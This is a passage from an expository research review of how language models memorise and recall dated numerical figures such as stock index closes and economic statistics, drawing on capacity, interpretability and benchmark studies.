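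Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger effect when they mixed their biographies with text that contained nothing useful. With seven tokens of this "junk" for every useful one, and 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold, from 1 bit per parameter to 0.05. The loss from the same 1 bit was smaller when the facts were repeated more, at threefold with 300 exposures and 1.3-fold with 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a web address at the top of a page, which suggests that a model may learn figures better from a source it can recognise as full of facts.

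A rough calculation shows why models are less likely to store rare facts. An 8-billion-parameter model that trains on 15 trillion tokens has about a thousandth of a bit of storage per token. Training lowers the average penalty, so it favours storing whatever reduces the total most. Storing a closing price reduces the penalty by up to 13 bits each time the figure appears. If it appears only five times in training, the same parameters would lower the penalty more by storing something that appears 5,000 times. The objection about shared parameters is therefore correct, but the number of exposures still largely determines which facts are stored.

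### How often the text states the value

Li's questions give indirect evidence of how often training text states a dated value. Some ask for the name of an institution or place, and others for the year it was founded. He grouped the questions by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the subject and averaged the results over the models he tested.

| Wikipedia editions covering the subject | Correct on the name | Correct on the year |
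|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Fame helps models recall names more than it helps them recall years, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the last row rests on only 39 questions. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge but only a few say when it opened. This fits another of his results, that models recall the founding years of journals better than the journals' fame would predict, and the founding years of towns worse. He suggests this is because bibliographies are full of journals' dates, while a town's date usually appears once, in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

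The S&P 500 is an extreme example of the pattern seen with the famous bridge. News reports mention the index constantly, but they give its level for 11 July 2017 mainly on that day and the next. After that, the figure appears mostly in tables of historical prices, next to thousands of similar numbers.

### Digits and tokens

Llama 3 has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it writes 2,425.53 as five tokens: 2, a comma, 425, a point and 53. Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. In Llama 3's version, the 2 takes almost no storage because the index stayed between 2,000 and 3,000 for years. The 425 takes about 6.6 bits if the model can use the previous close, and the 53 takes another 6.6 because all hundred endings are about equally likely. About half of the storage for a close therefore goes to the two digits after the decimal point, which matter least to most people who ask.

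Levy and Geva (2024) showed in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that the model also handles numbers in pieces internally. They gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers and found that most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. Inside the model, they found a separate circle for each digit of a number, with 0 to 9 arranged like hours on a clock. Reading each digit off its circle recovered the whole number about 91 percent of the time, while reading the number's value off a single large circle worked less than 1 percent of the time. When they turned one circle halfway, which should change 375 to 325, the output changed exactly as intended in only 10 to 15 percent of cases, so the model probably doesn't rely on the digit circles alone.

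Later work suggests that models represent both a number's size and its digits. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), size explained 55 to 63 percent of the differences between a model's representations of numbers, and the number of digits explained 8 to 15 percent. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), researchers recovered exact whole numbers from wave-like patterns in the embedding tables of many models.

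Some recent models still make digit errors. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash had to count the items in long lists. Of its 47 wrong answers in ordinary numerals, 32 were exactly 100 too low. GPT-5.4 made no errors of 50 or 100, but its lists had at most 300 items.

These are errors in adding and counting, and recalled figures may go wrong differently. If a recalled figure is wrong by one digit, the error would be hard to spot. For 11 July 2017, an answer of 2,325.53 differs from the correct figure by one digit but is 100 points off, while 2,431.18 looks quite different but is less than 6 points off.

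### Whether numbers are harder to recall than names

Some tests suggest that exact figures are harder for models to memorize than other kinds of facts. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on one kind of fact at a time memorized 76 percent of books' authors and 21 percent of companies' longitudes. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that models did unusually badly, compared with people, on Japanese quiz questions with numerical answers. But many of those questions involve counting, such as how many US states have a coastline, so they test more than memory.

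Other results suggest that numbers are not always harder to memorize. Lu and colleagues also found that the names of companies' legal representatives were harder to memorize than their longitudes. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), researchers trained a small model on 200 facts of each of five kinds, with identical training for each. The model had ample capacity for these facts and reproduced 98 to 99 percent of them, and populations and birth years were no harder than capitals and founders.

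The type of answer matters less than how many plausible answers there are and how exact the answer has to be. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that three recent models recalled the gender of public figures more than 99.9 percent of the time. They were right only 95 to 97 percent of the time about whether the person was still alive, which is also a yes-or-no fact, perhaps because the answer can change after training ends.

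Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, built a system that answers factual questions from the memory of a 24-billion-parameter model. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.95 on which countries border each other and 0.53 on the city where a person died. On questions with numeric answers, it scored 0.77 for the areas of places and 0.23 for the capacity of sports grounds and other venues, where it often confused a venue with a larger one of a similar name in the same city.

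Its numerical answers counted as correct if they were within 5 percent. This considerably reduces what a model has to store, since it leaves only about 23 distinguishable answers between 1,000 and 10,000, or 4.5 bits. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revision of a widely used test of factual recall, made a similar change. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the whole test, which also includes names, places and dates. Under the 5 percent rule, any answer from about 2,305 to 2,546 would be correct for the S&P 500 on 11 July 2017, so a model could answer 2,425 for every trading day that summer and always be right.

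## How the date in a question selects one value

A model that gives the same figure for every day of a summer may be close each time, but it isn't using the date. Under the third premise, a model that gives the S&P 500's close for 11 July and not for 10 July has to hold both figures and use the date in the question to choose between them.

In some models the date has very little effect on the answer. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked the open model Mistral 7B who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly named Nawaz Sharif, but gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. They also deleted the year from the end of 3,000 questions about old news stories. Six models, including GPT-4, still correctly answered 51 to 61 percent of the questions they had gotten right with the year. Many of these questions presumably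 describe something that happened only once, so the year adds nothing. A good score on dated questions therefore doesn't show that a model uses the dates.

*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* tested whether 18 models could tell right dates from wrong ones for 2,003 well-known facts. A model passed a comparison if, for example, it gave "Barack Obama" a higher probability as US president in 2011 than in 1998. The five best models passed 72 to 83 percent of comparisons, but the most consistent model passed every comparison for only 6 percent of the facts. This standard is strict because each fact had about 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones, and a model had to pass every comparison between them.

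The probability changed with distance in time, which is more relevant to a series. Averaged over the 18 models, it was highest during the period when the fact was true and fell gradually outside it, so it was almost as high for the nearest wrong dates as for the right ones. These facts all held for more than three years, while an unemployment rate applies to a single month.

### Following the year from the question to the answer

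Researchers have recently begun to study how a date affects an answer inside the model, and Niwa and colleagues give the most detailed account. Understanding it takes a little background on how these models work.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the token's state, which every layer updates in two steps. First, through attention, each token takes in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, which can draw on different tokens. Then a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's state separately. The model predicts the next word from the last token's state after the final layer.

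Given the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the model predicts the club from its internal state at "for", so information about 2010 has to reach that state. Niwa and colleagues tested prompts like this one, using facts whose answers changed between 2010 and 2020. Each prompt began with five completed examples about other people, relations and years. The researchers kept a subject only if the model answered correctly for at least two years that had different answers, such as Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020.

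#### Two places where the year enters

One of their methods, attention knockout, stops one token from attending to another in nine neighbouring layers at a time. The researchers record how far this lowers the probability of the right answer, and a drop means the model was relying on that link.

Blocking attention from "Cristiano Ronaldo" to "2010" in the early to middle layers hurt the prediction. Blocking attention from the last word, "for", to "2010" did little in the early layers but hurt the prediction from the middle layers onward. Blocking it from "played" made little difference in any layer. These effects appeared in the same order in all four models. The year therefore reaches the answer by two routes. The subject takes in the year early and passes the result on, and the last word also attends to the year directly.

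#### The route through the subject

Niwa and colleagues tested how the year affects the subject's state using activation patching, which copies a state from one run of the model into another. They ran the model once with 2010 in the prompt and once with 2020. Then they repeated the 2020 run, but at one layer replaced the state of the name's last token with its state from the 2010 run. This raised the score for Real Madrid and lowered the score for Juventus. When a subject had answers for further years, the scores of those answers barely changed. So the state of "Ronaldo" in the 2010 prompt already favours the club for that year over the clubs for other years.

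There is a less interesting explanation, which is that the year adds a general "this is 2010" signal, the same for every subject. If so, the subject's state *h* in one year would be its state in another year plus a shift τ that doesn't depend on who the subject is:

h(2010) ≈ h(2020) + τ(2010, 2020)

Niwa and colleagues estimated the shift τ from other subjects and added it to the 2020 state, while blocking the model from reading the year anywhere else. The true 2010 state recovered 24 to 38 percent of the gap in scores between the two runs, depending on the model. The shift estimated from other subjects recovered between −1 and 10 percent, at most about a quarter of the true state's effect. The model's state is therefore closer to a single representation of "Ronaldo in 2010" than to the sum of separate representations of "Ronaldo" and "2010".

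If this carries over to data series, it affects how a model learns them. A model that had learned to use a general date signal for unemployment could use it for inflation too, just as one row label in a spreadsheet applies to every column. If the effect of the date is mostly specific to the subject, the model has to learn the link between dates and values separately for each series.

The relation, such as "played for", takes effect when attention heads read the result from the subject. Changing the relation, say to "was attending", changed which heads read from the subject far more than changing the year did. When the researchers removed what the most relation-sensitive tenth of heads read from the subject, 52 to 67 percent of the correct predictions changed. Doing the same for an equal number of comparable heads chosen at random changed 8 to 12 percent.

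#### The direct route

To test the direct route, Niwa and colleagues took what "for" receives from the year in the 2010 run, subtracted what it receives in the 2020 run, and added the difference to the 2020 run. This recovered 37 to 49 percent of the gap in scores. When they repeated this with the MLPs at the last token held to their 2020 outputs, it recovered 1 percent or less. The MLPs in the upper layers turn what "for" receives from "2010", which doesn't favour any club by itself, into a preference for Real Madrid.

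The two routes work in parallel. When the researchers opened them one at a time, the separate gains added up to within 5 percent of the gain from opening both in three models, and within 7 percent in the fourth. Both routes helped on 73 to 82 percent of the prompts where either did, though the share drops to between 42 and 66 percent if tiny gains don't count. Together they accounted for 69 to 90 percent of the year's total effect, so some of it comes through other routes.

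The balance between the two routes depends on the kind of fact. For political offices, 64 to 75 percent of their combined effect came through the subject. For sports teams it was 20 to 46 percent, so the answer for Ronaldo's club depends more on the direct route.

The route through the subject works only if the year comes first, because a token can use information only from the tokens before it. In "Who did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2010?" the year comes after the name, so this route is unavailable. Wallat and colleagues found that moving the year to the front of a question improved the scores of all six models they tested, but only by 1 to 5 percent in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 26.3 to 27.6 percent correct. The extra route may explain part of the gain, but the gain is so small that models evidently do almost as well without it.

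### Temporal heads

In an earlier study, *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that specialise in time. They switched off the components of three small models one by one to find which ones each fact depended on. They compared facts tied to a year, such as the president of South Korea in 2004, with fixed facts, such as the number of sides of a triangle. A few attention heads, which they named temporal heads, mattered for nearly all the facts tied to a year and for none of the fixed ones. Switching off these heads had the following effect on the average probability of the right answer.

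| Model | Temporal heads switched off | Facts tied to a year | Fixed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

Switching off these heads has a small effect that is specific to time. When Park and colleagues did this, the models kept 73 to 88 percent of their performance on facts tied to a year, so dates also affect answers through other parts of the model, consistent with parallel routes. Niwa and colleagues removed only what the most year-sensitive heads read from the subject, which changed just 2 to 5 percent of answers. The two results are compatible because Park and colleagues switched off whole heads, which also read the year itself.

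Park and colleagues also used a temporal head to correct a wrong answer. They recorded the head's output on prompts that the model answered correctly for a given year, then added that output to a prompt on which the model had the year wrong. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to the correct Dmitry Medvedev. Medvedev must already have been in the parameters, but the model had failed to select him. Their sample source prompt concerns South Korea's president, which suggests that part of the signal carries over between subjects, like the quarter or less that Niwa and colleagues attribute to a shared shift.

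With the heads turned off, confusion was worst around the years when the office changed hands, such as 2002 to 2003 and 2007 to 2008 for South Korea. A monthly series has a change like this every month.

The same heads also responded, more weakly, when the prompt gave the year indirectly, as in "the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". Other tests suggest that indirect dates work much less well than explicit years. When Wallat and colleagues replaced a year with a phrase like "5 years ago", models got wrong 28 to 50 percent of the questions they had answered correctly before, although every model could work out which year the phrase meant. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a test of whether models match a sentence's tense to its date. When the prompt named an event instead of a year, the models favoured the past tense even for future events.

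### From years to months and days

These findings may not apply to a question about March 2017, because Niwa and colleagues tested only years, not months or days. They studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one prompt format and eleven possible years. Smaller models gave too few right answers to study, and larger ones required too much computation, since the experiments need about 150 times as much as an ordinary prediction. They also didn't examine questions the models got wrong, so their results describe how selection works when it succeeds, but not how often it fails.

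They also measured only the first token of each answer and left out pairs of answers that start with the same token. That is reasonable for football clubs, but for the S&P 500 it would exclude almost every pair of interest, because every close from the summer of 2017 starts with a 2. Picking 2,425.53 over 2,427.43 requires the date to still affect the choice several tokens into the answer.

Some evidence suggests that models are less accurate when asked for finer dates. Wallat and colleagues gave their models short descriptions of events from 1750 to 2023 and asked when each one happened. Accuracy on the exact date was 27 percent lower than accuracy on the year for GPT-4 and 75 percent lower for Llama 3.1 8B. Some drop was inevitable because an exact date is much harder to give than a year. The test also runs from event to date, the reverse of looking up a figure for a given date.

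#### Dates in fragments

Before a date can select anything, the model has to recognise it, and the odd places where tokenisers cut dates can get in the way. Written as 20250312, the date 12 March 2025 can become 202, 503 and 12. The middle token holds the last digit of the year and both digits of the month. To measure this kind of damage, Bhatia and colleagues defined a fragmentation ratio:

F = 0.10 × (a component is split) + 0.10 × (a separator is lost) + 0.05 × (extra tokens) + 0.30 × θ

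The first two terms are yes-or-no. θ measures how much the tokens differ from the ideal ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the ideal tokens are 2025, 03 and 12. The tokeniser splits the year, which adds 0.10. The date has no separators and the tokeniser produces no extra tokens, so those terms add nothing. One of the three tokens matches an ideal one, so θ is 0.67 and adds 0.20, for a total of 0.30.

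Across six models and four historical periods, accuracy fell as this fragmentation ratio rose, with a correlation of −0.61. Fragmentation probably explains only part of the loss of up to 10 points on uncommon dates. Llama 3 splits dates about equally badly in every period, with ratios from 0.27 to 0.30, but its accuracy peaked on dates from 2010 to 2025 and dropped on older and future ones. Uncommon dates also appear less often in training text, which could explain the same pattern.

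The date's format matters too. GPT-4o-mini scored 71 percent when the date had slashes, as in 12/03/2025, and 61 percent when the digits ran together.

Larger models seem to combine the pieces of a date in earlier layers. Bhatia and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge, from a model's internal states, whether two differently written dates were the same day. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the classifiers reached 80 percent accuracy by layer 4 in a model with 7 billion parameters and by layer 12 in one with half a billion. For dates from 2010 to 2025, they reached it by layer 17 in the larger model and never reached it in the smaller one.

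*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports a large contrast between languages. On date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. Hausa and Arabic were the only low-resource languages tested, so the pattern needs to be checked in more languages. In English, German and Chinese, how closely a model's states for successive years followed a line predicted accuracy better than fragmentation did, with a correlation of 0.77 in English. Months and days had less consistent representations than years.

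None of this measures recall, and fragments are unlikely to be a problem for someone asking in English about "March 2017". The weaker representation of months and days might matter more, because the month or day is often all that distinguishes the right value in a series from the nearest wrong one.

### An experiment with invented monthly figures

*NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) contains the most direct test of selection by month. Kotawala invented a monthly series, "Synthetic Market Residual A", with 480 values from 1980 to 2019. He drew each value at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5 and rounded it to two decimals, so one month's value gives no clue to the next. By the formula in the previous section, each value takes about 11 bits and the whole series about 5,200, a trivial amount even for a small model.

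Kotawala held back 24 months and used the rest to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small body of text. Kotawala used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small set of new parameters and trains only those. Four versions of the training text stated each value 0, 1, 5 or 20 times, with filler to keep the total length the same. Training went through the text eight times, so each value appeared 0, 8, 40 or 160 times in total.

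Afterwards, Kotawala picked 30 months from the training set and scored five candidate values for each by the probability the model assigned them, adjusted for length. The candidates were the true value, the true value with its sign reversed, the true value for an adjacent month, a value from another invented series, and a random number between −10 and 10. Random guessing would rank the true value first 20 percent of the time.

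| Mentions of each value | Exposures | True value ranked first | Average rank of true value (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 3.33 |
| 1 | 8 | 13% | 3.33 |
| 5 | 40 | 67% | 1.48 |
| 20 | 160 | 93% | 1.07 |

With 30 months per test, the 10 and 13 percent are consistent with guessing. A single mention, repeated over eight passes, had no effect that this test could detect. Accuracy jumps between 8 and 40 exposures, which fits the threshold of about 35 that Lu and colleagues found. At five mentions, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Kotawala ran that version four times with different random starting points, and the true value ranked first in 29 of the 30 months in one run and in 15 in another.

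#### Ranking a value and producing it

Kotawala also asked the fine-tuned models for the values directly, in the question format they had trained on. After 20 mentions, the model gave all 30 values exactly. After five mentions, the answers were almost uncorrelated with the true values, with an average correlation of 0.04 across the four runs. Even the run that ranked 29 true values first produced only five of them.

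Ranking is easier than writing an answer. In the ranking test, the model compares the true value with four others, only one of which belongs to the same series. When it writes an answer, it can get any digit wrong or give the value for another month. Tests of commercial models usually show only what the model writes, so Kotawala concludes that they may understate what models have memorized. But the ranking test isn't always more sensitive. At 20 mentions, it missed two months that the model answered perfectly in writing, possibly because of the adjustment for length.

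#### Which wrong value wins

When the true value lost, it was usually to the value for the adjacent month. This happened in all 6 losses in one five-mention run, in 11 of 15 in another, and in 1 of the 2 losses at 20 mentions. If the losses were spread evenly over the four wrong candidates, about a quarter would be to the adjacent month's value. Kotawala takes this to mean that the model looks values up by date but can't always tell neighbouring dates apart.

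The values were random, so the model can't have confused two months because their figures were alike. But apart from the true value, the adjacent month's figure was the only candidate from the series the model had studied, and two of the others were made up for the test. A model that remembered the series' values but had only a vague idea of which month each belonged to would also prefer the adjacent month's figure. Adding the value for a distant month, say ten years away, would show whether the model favours neighbouring months in particular. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn the right numbers and attach them to the wrong months, but weaker evidence that the mistakes cluster around neighbouring months.

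#### What fine-tuning can show about pretraining

Kotawala presents the experiment as proof that repeated statements of dates and values are enough to make a model recall a series, not as a description of how large commercial models learned theirs. The experiment also supports two more general points: recall of dated figures rises steeply with exposure, and a model can rank the right figure above others before it can produce it. There is no obvious reason why either would be limited to fine-tuning.

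Kotawala's fine-tuning results do not show that a figure needs 20 mentions on the web. In fine-tuning, mentions come close together and little else competes with them, whereas in pretraining a model can forget a fact between mentions, as Chang and colleagues found. Kotawala's questions also had the same format as the training text, while a person asking about a closing level rarely words the question like a table of historical prices. Both differences make the fine-tuned model's task easier. Commercial models, however, are far larger, and larger models can recall facts from fewer mentions.

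Kotawala's main test also fine-tuned the model on only one series, though three other invented series, with different names and units, gave similar results at five mentions. Market reports give several indexes' closing values together, so a model learning from them has to use the name of the index as well as the date. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can do this.

### When neighbouring periods blend

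With real data series, a model may also mix several stored values instead of picking one. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, examines this possibility using the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy. The growth rates recalled by Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in 2024, were much smoother than the published ones, as they would be if the model were averaging each quarter with its neighbours.

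If the average includes later quarters, news from the next quarter should leak into the figure for this one. Crane and colleagues asked the model for the growth rate first published for each quarter and told it to ignore anything that became known later. They then compared two quantities:

ε(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

ω(t+1) = y(t+1) − forecast of y(t+1) made in quarter t

Here y is the published growth rate and ŷ the recalled one, so ε is the recall error. The forecast is the median from a regular survey of professional forecasters, and ω is the surprise, the part of next quarter's growth that they didn't expect. If the model's memory of a quarter contains nothing from the next one, ε and ω should be unrelated. If good news from the next quarter affects that memory, it raises ŷ and lowers ε, so ε and ω should be negatively related.

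The table shows how much ε changed for a surprise of one percentage point, with standard errors in brackets. The controls are the quarter's growth, growth in the two previous quarters and the forecast.

| Period | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2024 | −0.04 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| 1960–1989 | −0.11 (0.11) | −0.27 (0.04) |
| 1990–2024, leaving out 2020 | −0.03 (0.05) | −0.16 (0.04) |

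The effect is clear in both shorter periods with controls, but it is not detectable in any period without them. Among quarters with the same growth and history, a next quarter one point better than expected is associated with a recalled figure 0.27 points higher in the earlier period and 0.16 points higher in the later one.

The regression also controlled for growth in the quarter itself. Between 1960 and 1989, the error rose by 0.77 points for each extra point of that growth, so the recalled figure rose by only 0.23 points. This was slightly less than it rose for each point of surprise in the following quarter. From 1990, the recalled figure rose by 0.49 points for each extra point of growth in the quarter itself, still less than half the actual change.

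Crane and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. The main reason for doubt is that the effect is missing without controls, since strong smoothing ought to appear in the simpler comparison too. Timing may explain this. Forecasters answer the survey in the middle of a quarter, before its growth rate is published. If an unexpectedly strong quarter tends to precede another, large surprises will often follow strong quarters, which are the ones the model understates. Understating this quarter raises ε while the leak from the next one lowers it, so the two could roughly cancel until the controls separate them. The period that includes 2020 shows no effect even with controls, but the pandemic's swings were so large that they may hide any effect.

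The test also assumes that the forecasters used everything knowable at the time. If they missed something, a model could have used it without any knowledge of the future. Crane and colleagues think this unlikely, since a model that could outdo professional forecasters should have made fewer errors about the quarter it was asked to recall. They also found that the model mixed first and revised figures for the same quarter, a separate problem from mixing quarters, discussed below.

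If the result holds, it describes a different kind of error from the one in Kotawala's experiment. A model that attaches the wrong month to a figure gives a number that was correct for another month, which a user could find a row or two away in the table, whereas a blend of neighbouring quarters may match no published figure.

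## How accurately models recall real series

A large model has ample capacity to store the S&P 500's closing levels, and Kotawala's experiment with invented series showed that a model can learn which month a value belongs to if the pairing is repeated often enough. Whether commercial models have learned real series this way has to be measured. Several groups have asked models for published figures and checked the answers, and some of the results are far better than this report's argument would suggest.

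### Economic statistics

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023. Their closed-book questions named a series and a date and asked for a precise number. They compared the answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with those for the next 17 months, which the model could not have learned about. The average error in the table ignores sign, so answers 0.1 points too high and 0.1 points too low both count as 0.1.

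| Series | Average error, 1990 to September 2023 | Average error, October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points (six quarters) |

The unemployment result is hard to explain unless GPT-4o had memorized the rates. Always guessing the previous month's rate would give an average error of about 0.11 points, if the rate moves as assumed earlier, while GPT-4o's average error was 0.03. The published rates have one decimal place. If GPT-4o's answers did too, every wrong answer was off by at least 0.1, so it must have given the exact rate for at least about two thirds of the 405 months.

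The result for payrolls is even stronger. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first published figure for the number of jobs US employers added each month. Its average error was 0.00 percent over the 108 months from October 2014 to September 2023. A single answer off by 5,000 jobs in a month when employers added 200,000 would have raised that average to 0.02 percent. Payroll figures vary too much from month to month for a model to guess them this well, and GPT-4o's average error was 97 percent for the months after its training.

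Over the whole period from 1990, the average payroll error was 66 percent. Some of that comes from months when employers added almost no jobs, because a miss of 50,000 is then an enormous percentage error. But other series show the same gap between recent and older dates. For the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect the stock market to be, the error was 6.7 percent over the whole period and 0.3 percent over the last nine years. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that training text covers recent years more densely.

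A model can have a small error without having memorized the figures. GPT-4o's error on the euro area's unemployment rate was smaller for the months after its training (0.11 points) than for the period from 2000 to September 2023 (0.24 points), presumably because the rate barely moved in those months.

### What an error of 0.61 percent means

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's close on each of 8,488 trading days before its training cutoff, and its average error was 0.61 percent. To get answers for later dates, they told the model that its training data ran to the end of 2025, and the average error rose to 16.9 percent.

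The contrast shows that GPT-4o remembers something about the index, but not necessarily the daily closes, since a model that remembered only a rough chart would show the same contrast. At a level of 2,425.53, an error of 0.61 percent is about 15 points. After the cutoff, nearly all the error came from answers that were too low, as if the model had stayed near the last level it knew while the market rose.

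One version of the test offers a better comparison because the question included the two previous closes. On days after its training, when GPT-4o could not have remembered the answer, its error was 0.64 percent. The index usually moves by less than 1 percent in a day, so anyone who knows yesterday's level can get within about 0.6 percent without knowing today's.

The direction of change helps distinguish memory from a good guess. Lopez-Lira and colleagues counted how often the model's answer was on the correct side of the previous day's level. Before the cutoff, with no closing values supplied, GPT-4o got the direction right on 81 percent of days. After the cutoff, with two closing values supplied, it was right on 54 percent, which is also the share of days on which the index rises. If GPT-4o always got the direction right on days it remembered and had a 54 percent chance on the others, it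 would have to remember nearly 60 percent of days to reach 81 percent.

Those days are mostly recent. Lopez-Lira and colleagues split the period into four in a test that also told the model to ignore everything after the end of 1999 or 2015. This instruction made little visible difference.

| Period | Trading days | Average error | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 2,528 | 1.39% | 59% |
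| 2000–2008 | 2,262 | 0.67% | 74% |
| 2009–2015 | 1,762 | 0.05% | 97% |
| 2016–2023 | 1,946 | 0.03% | 98% |

The four errors average 0.61 percent when weighted by the number of days, the same as in the original test. So that figure combines near-exact recall of about 3,700 recent closes with much less accurate recall of older ones. The years before 2009 account for 97 percent of the total error.

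The close on 11 July 2017 falls in the last period. An error of 0.03 percent would be about 0.7 points, less than the 1.90 points between that close and the previous day's. GPT-4o would therefore probably give 2,425.53 or a number very close to it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues don't report how often the answers matched to the last digit. An average error of 0.03 percent could mean that every answer was slightly off, or that 97 in 100 were exact and the other three were off by 1 percent.

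This is the strongest evidence against the claim that models can't recall dated figures. It is also hard to reconcile with the second premise. Perhaps so many websites carry tables of historical prices that even the closing price on an ordinary day appears often, or perhaps a large model needs fewer exposures than a small one. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training text, so nobody outside the company can count how often these prices appear in it.

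### Smaller companies and less famous indexes

GPT-4o recalls other stock indexes less accurately than the S&P 500. Its average error on daily closes was 0.53 percent for the Dow Jones Industrial Average and 1.80 percent for the Nasdaq Composite. On month-end levels of foreign indexes, its average error was 1.2 percent for London's FTSE 100, 1.6 percent for Japan's Nikkei 225, 6.7 percent for China's SSE Composite and 10.5 percent for the Euro Stoxx 50.

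The clearest gradient in recall is among individual companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sorted US companies into five groups by market value, drew 50 from each group every year, and asked for their month-end share prices. The table covers January 2014 to September 2023. For the last column, the question included the two previous month-end prices.

| Companies by market value | Average error | Direction right | Average error, given two earlier prices |
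|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | 3.2% | 80% | 3.3% |
| Second | 4.8% | 69% | 5.5% |
| Middle | 6.5% | 64% | 6.7% |
| Fourth | 10.2% | 59% | 8.6% |
| Smallest fifth | 15.2% | 49% | 10.7% |

Giving GPT-4o earlier prices didn't help for the largest companies, which suggests that it was already using something better. For the smallest, these prices cut the error by almost a third, so the model's memory was less accurate than a price from a month or two before. It was no better than chance at recalling whether the smallest companies' prices had risen or fallen.

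(The direction scores are less useful when the question supplies earlier prices. GPT-4o then scored 72 to 76 percent even for months after its training. Nobody can predict monthly share prices that well, so the scoring probably rewards something other than memory.)

Recall was sometimes inaccurate even for famous companies. The average error was 0.4 percent for Meta, which listed in 2012, but 36 percent for Apple, whose share splits have changed its recorded past prices several times.

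### Dates from headlines

Another test went in the opposite direction, from events to dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o about nine front-page Wall Street Journal headlines from a single day, with the date removed. For headlines from before the cutoff, the model named the right year 98 percent of the time, the right month 90 percent of the time and the exact day 47 percent of the time, and it was off by an average of 9.5 days. For headlines from after the cutoff, the scores fell to 29, 21 and 8 percent.

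Headlines contain clues, such as a holiday or an election, so some of the early success may be inference rather than recall. Accuracy fell from 90 percent for the month to 47 percent for the day. GPT-4o nevertheless seems to match recent S&P 500 closes to the right day nearly every time. This may be because price tables print the date next to each figure, while headlines in running text often have no date nearby.

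In a variant, the model also had to give the S&P 500's close on the next trading day. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report an average error of 0.01 percent before the cutoff and 0.22 percent after it. The 0.22 percent figure can't be right, because the model misdated the post-cutoff headlines by 457 days on average, and its error was 0.64 percent even when it was given the two previous closes. The reported numbers are probably fractions, meaning errors of 1 and 22 percent.

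### Two very different results for GDP

The Federal Reserve study found weaker recall. Crane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly values of four US series, ten times each, and averaged the answers. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, relative to today's revised data. Industrial production is the output of factories, mines and utilities.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
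|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model did well on the two smooth series and poorly on the two that swing from quarter to quarter. For GDP it followed recessions and recoveries but missed many of the quarterly moves, and for industrial production it caught almost none of them. Errors are larger for older decades, but Crane and colleagues warn against attributing this entirely to scarcer training text. The economy was also more volatile then, and the smoothing described earlier causes larger errors when a series moves more.

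Recall also weakened just before the cutoff. For most of the series, errors roughly doubled over the last year of training data. News stories about a figure appear immediately, but books and academic papers that discuss it come out months or years later.

An error of 1.07 points for GDP growth in the 2010s is about seven times the 0.15 that Lopez-Lira and colleagues found for GPT-4o. The most obvious possible explanation is that the two papers define growth differently. Crane and colleagues use annualised quarterly growth, which is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. Lopez-Lira and colleagues at one point describe their measure as year-over-year growth, which is much steadier and would be easier to recall.

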